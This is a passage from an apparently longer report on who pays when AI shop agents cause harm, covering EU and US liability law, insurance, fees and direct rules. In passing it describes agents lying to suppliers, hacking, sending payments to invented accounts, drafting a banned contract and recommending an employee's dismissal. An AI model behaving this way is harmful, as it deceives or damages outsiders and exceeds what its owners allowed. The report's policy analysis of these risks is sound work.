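The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with part of this problem. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It counts software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can win by showing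 that a defect and its link to the harm are likely, unless the company rebuts this.

But the directive covers few of the harms in the outside-cost record. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. A customer injured by a defect in an agent could claim, but a supplier who loses an afternoon could not, nor could a customer who loses only money by paying into an invented account.

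Who pays also depends on who made the agent. Under the directive, a company is a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own name or develops one for its own use. A shop that only uses an agent it bought generally is not a manufacturer, unless it substantially changes the agent. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model's developer, can also be liable. No contract can remove the injured person's rights, but contracts can still affect who bears financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer.

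National laws on negligence and contract remain in force, and courts may extend them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of Google's business. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). An agent's emails to suppliers seem at least as closely tied to its owner's business, but the German case concerned published answers.

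The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted new liability rules and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Socialists and Greens have a fair argument, because the product directive's limits leave purely financial losses, the most likely kind from a shop agent, to 27 sets of national rules.

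Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else, according to the text on FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If a supplier sued Andon Market's owner, the owner therefore could not argue that Luna had acted autonomously, but the supplier would still have to prove its case.

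US federal law has larger gaps. The main hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. It is also unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it should pay. The White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that "no one could be liable under current law" for some acts that would be crimes if a person did them.

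In autumn 2026, Congress was considering several proposals on liability for AI agents. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would amend the hacking law to make operators liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, and would make suing easier for third parties (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would cover more of the people a shop agent might harm, since the Senate bill concerns only hacking.

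Even a victim with perfect proof cannot collect from an owner who has no money. In the ledger, the agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing $500,000 of damage, an average of $50 a day. A shop with $60,000 can lose no more than that, so the risk costs it an average of $6 a day. The directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes.

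### Compulsory insurance

The usual solution when owners cannot pay for the harm their agents cause is to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers. The insurer compensates victims, and a premium that reflects the risk makes the owner pay for it in advance. Insurers can also refuse to cover a shop that sets no spending cap for its agent.

The main difficulty for insurers is that all the agents they cover could fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $500,000 loss. A premium of $500 per shop covers the average yearly loss. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $2 million is enough in more than 99% of years. But if the shops' agents all use the same model and fail together once in 1,000 years, the insurer needs $500 million, even though the average loss is the same. A government could promise to cover losses beyond the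 insurer's reserve, although owners would then have less reason to avoid the most popular model. Insurers could encourage owners to use a wider range of models by charging less for those that few of their customers use.

According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many organisations. Most of the cyber insurers in the article are instead clarifying their existing policies. These policies are usually written for break-ins, but an agent can do damage using access that its owner gave it. Insurers also have few past claims to use in setting a price.

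Ordinary business liability policies are changing faster. Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One, *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies for products and completed work and removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another applies to general liability policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how far such exclusions reach. If a shop's agent ordered an unsafe heater that burned a customer, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the AI, and the shop could reply that it arose out of the heater.

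More insurers are asking state regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An owner should therefore read the policy before letting an agent trade. Even if the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may add an exclusion at the next renewal.

Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell dedicated cover for risks such as a model performing badly or inventing information. A startup called Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports. Insuring the agents it monitors would give Harbor a reason to monitor well, but a fault in its monitoring could affect every customer at once. Making insurance compulsory before this market has grown could force out careful owners who cannot find a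 policy.

### Taxes and fees

Liability and insurance do little about harms too small for anyone to file a claim over. If an agent wastes ten minutes of outsiders' time a day, and that time is worth $30 an hour, a government could charge its owner $5 a day. Nobody would have to prove a particular loss, and owners would stop running agents that earned less than the fee.

A flat fee charges a careful agent owner as much as a careless one. Charging by the message would encourage owners to have their agents send fewer, longer messages, which might waste just as much of recipients' time. A fee based on measured harm would be fairer. Harm could perhaps be measured by surveying people who received a random sample of the messages each owner's agents sent, though the surveys could cost small businesses more than the fee.

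The right fee is even harder to set when much of the harm comes from rare events. A regulator who studied the agent in the ledger for 3,000 agent-days would most likely miss the $500,000 loss and set the fee at about $20 a day instead of $70. The fee would go to the government unless the law directed it to the people whose time the agents wasted.

### Direct rules

Rules can prevent harm that money would not repair. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). When an employer relies mainly on an automated system, a person must corroborate its output and the worker must receive a notice (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

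Luna's dismissal of its employee shows how hard it is to write such a rule well. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, but they had also prompted Luna towards it. A reviewer who approves every recommendation might satisfy the rule's wording without exercising any judgment. Regulators can test for this by checking how often reviewers disagree with the system and whether they catch planted errors.

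The broader objection is that lawmakers know less than owners about what agents do, and their rules go out of date quickly. Lawmakers passed the EU's AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, but it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Even a rule that covers exactly the right danger may not stop an agent. The agent Seymour Cash drafted an onion contract that a 1958 law banned, and withdrew only when an employee pointed out the ban.

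A rule can also protect an agent's client without protecting outsiders. Senator Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* presents this as protection for consumers. A fiduciary duty could help someone whose shopping agent takes secret commissions, but an agent that lies to a supplier to get its client a lower price is already putting that client first. Protecting outsiders such as the supplier would require a separate duty to be honest with them.

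No single remedy works for every kind of loss. Strict liability suits the $2,000 losses, which are large enough to claim and small enough for most shops to pay. The $500,000 loss needs insurance as well, with a reserve large enough to cover many shops failing at once. A modest fee suits the wasted minutes. Direct rules are best kept for acts such as dismissals and police reports, where payment comes too late. All four remedies would work better if owners had to keep complete logs and identify their agents to the people they deal with, because victims who don't know an agent was involved cannot claim, complain or answer a survey.
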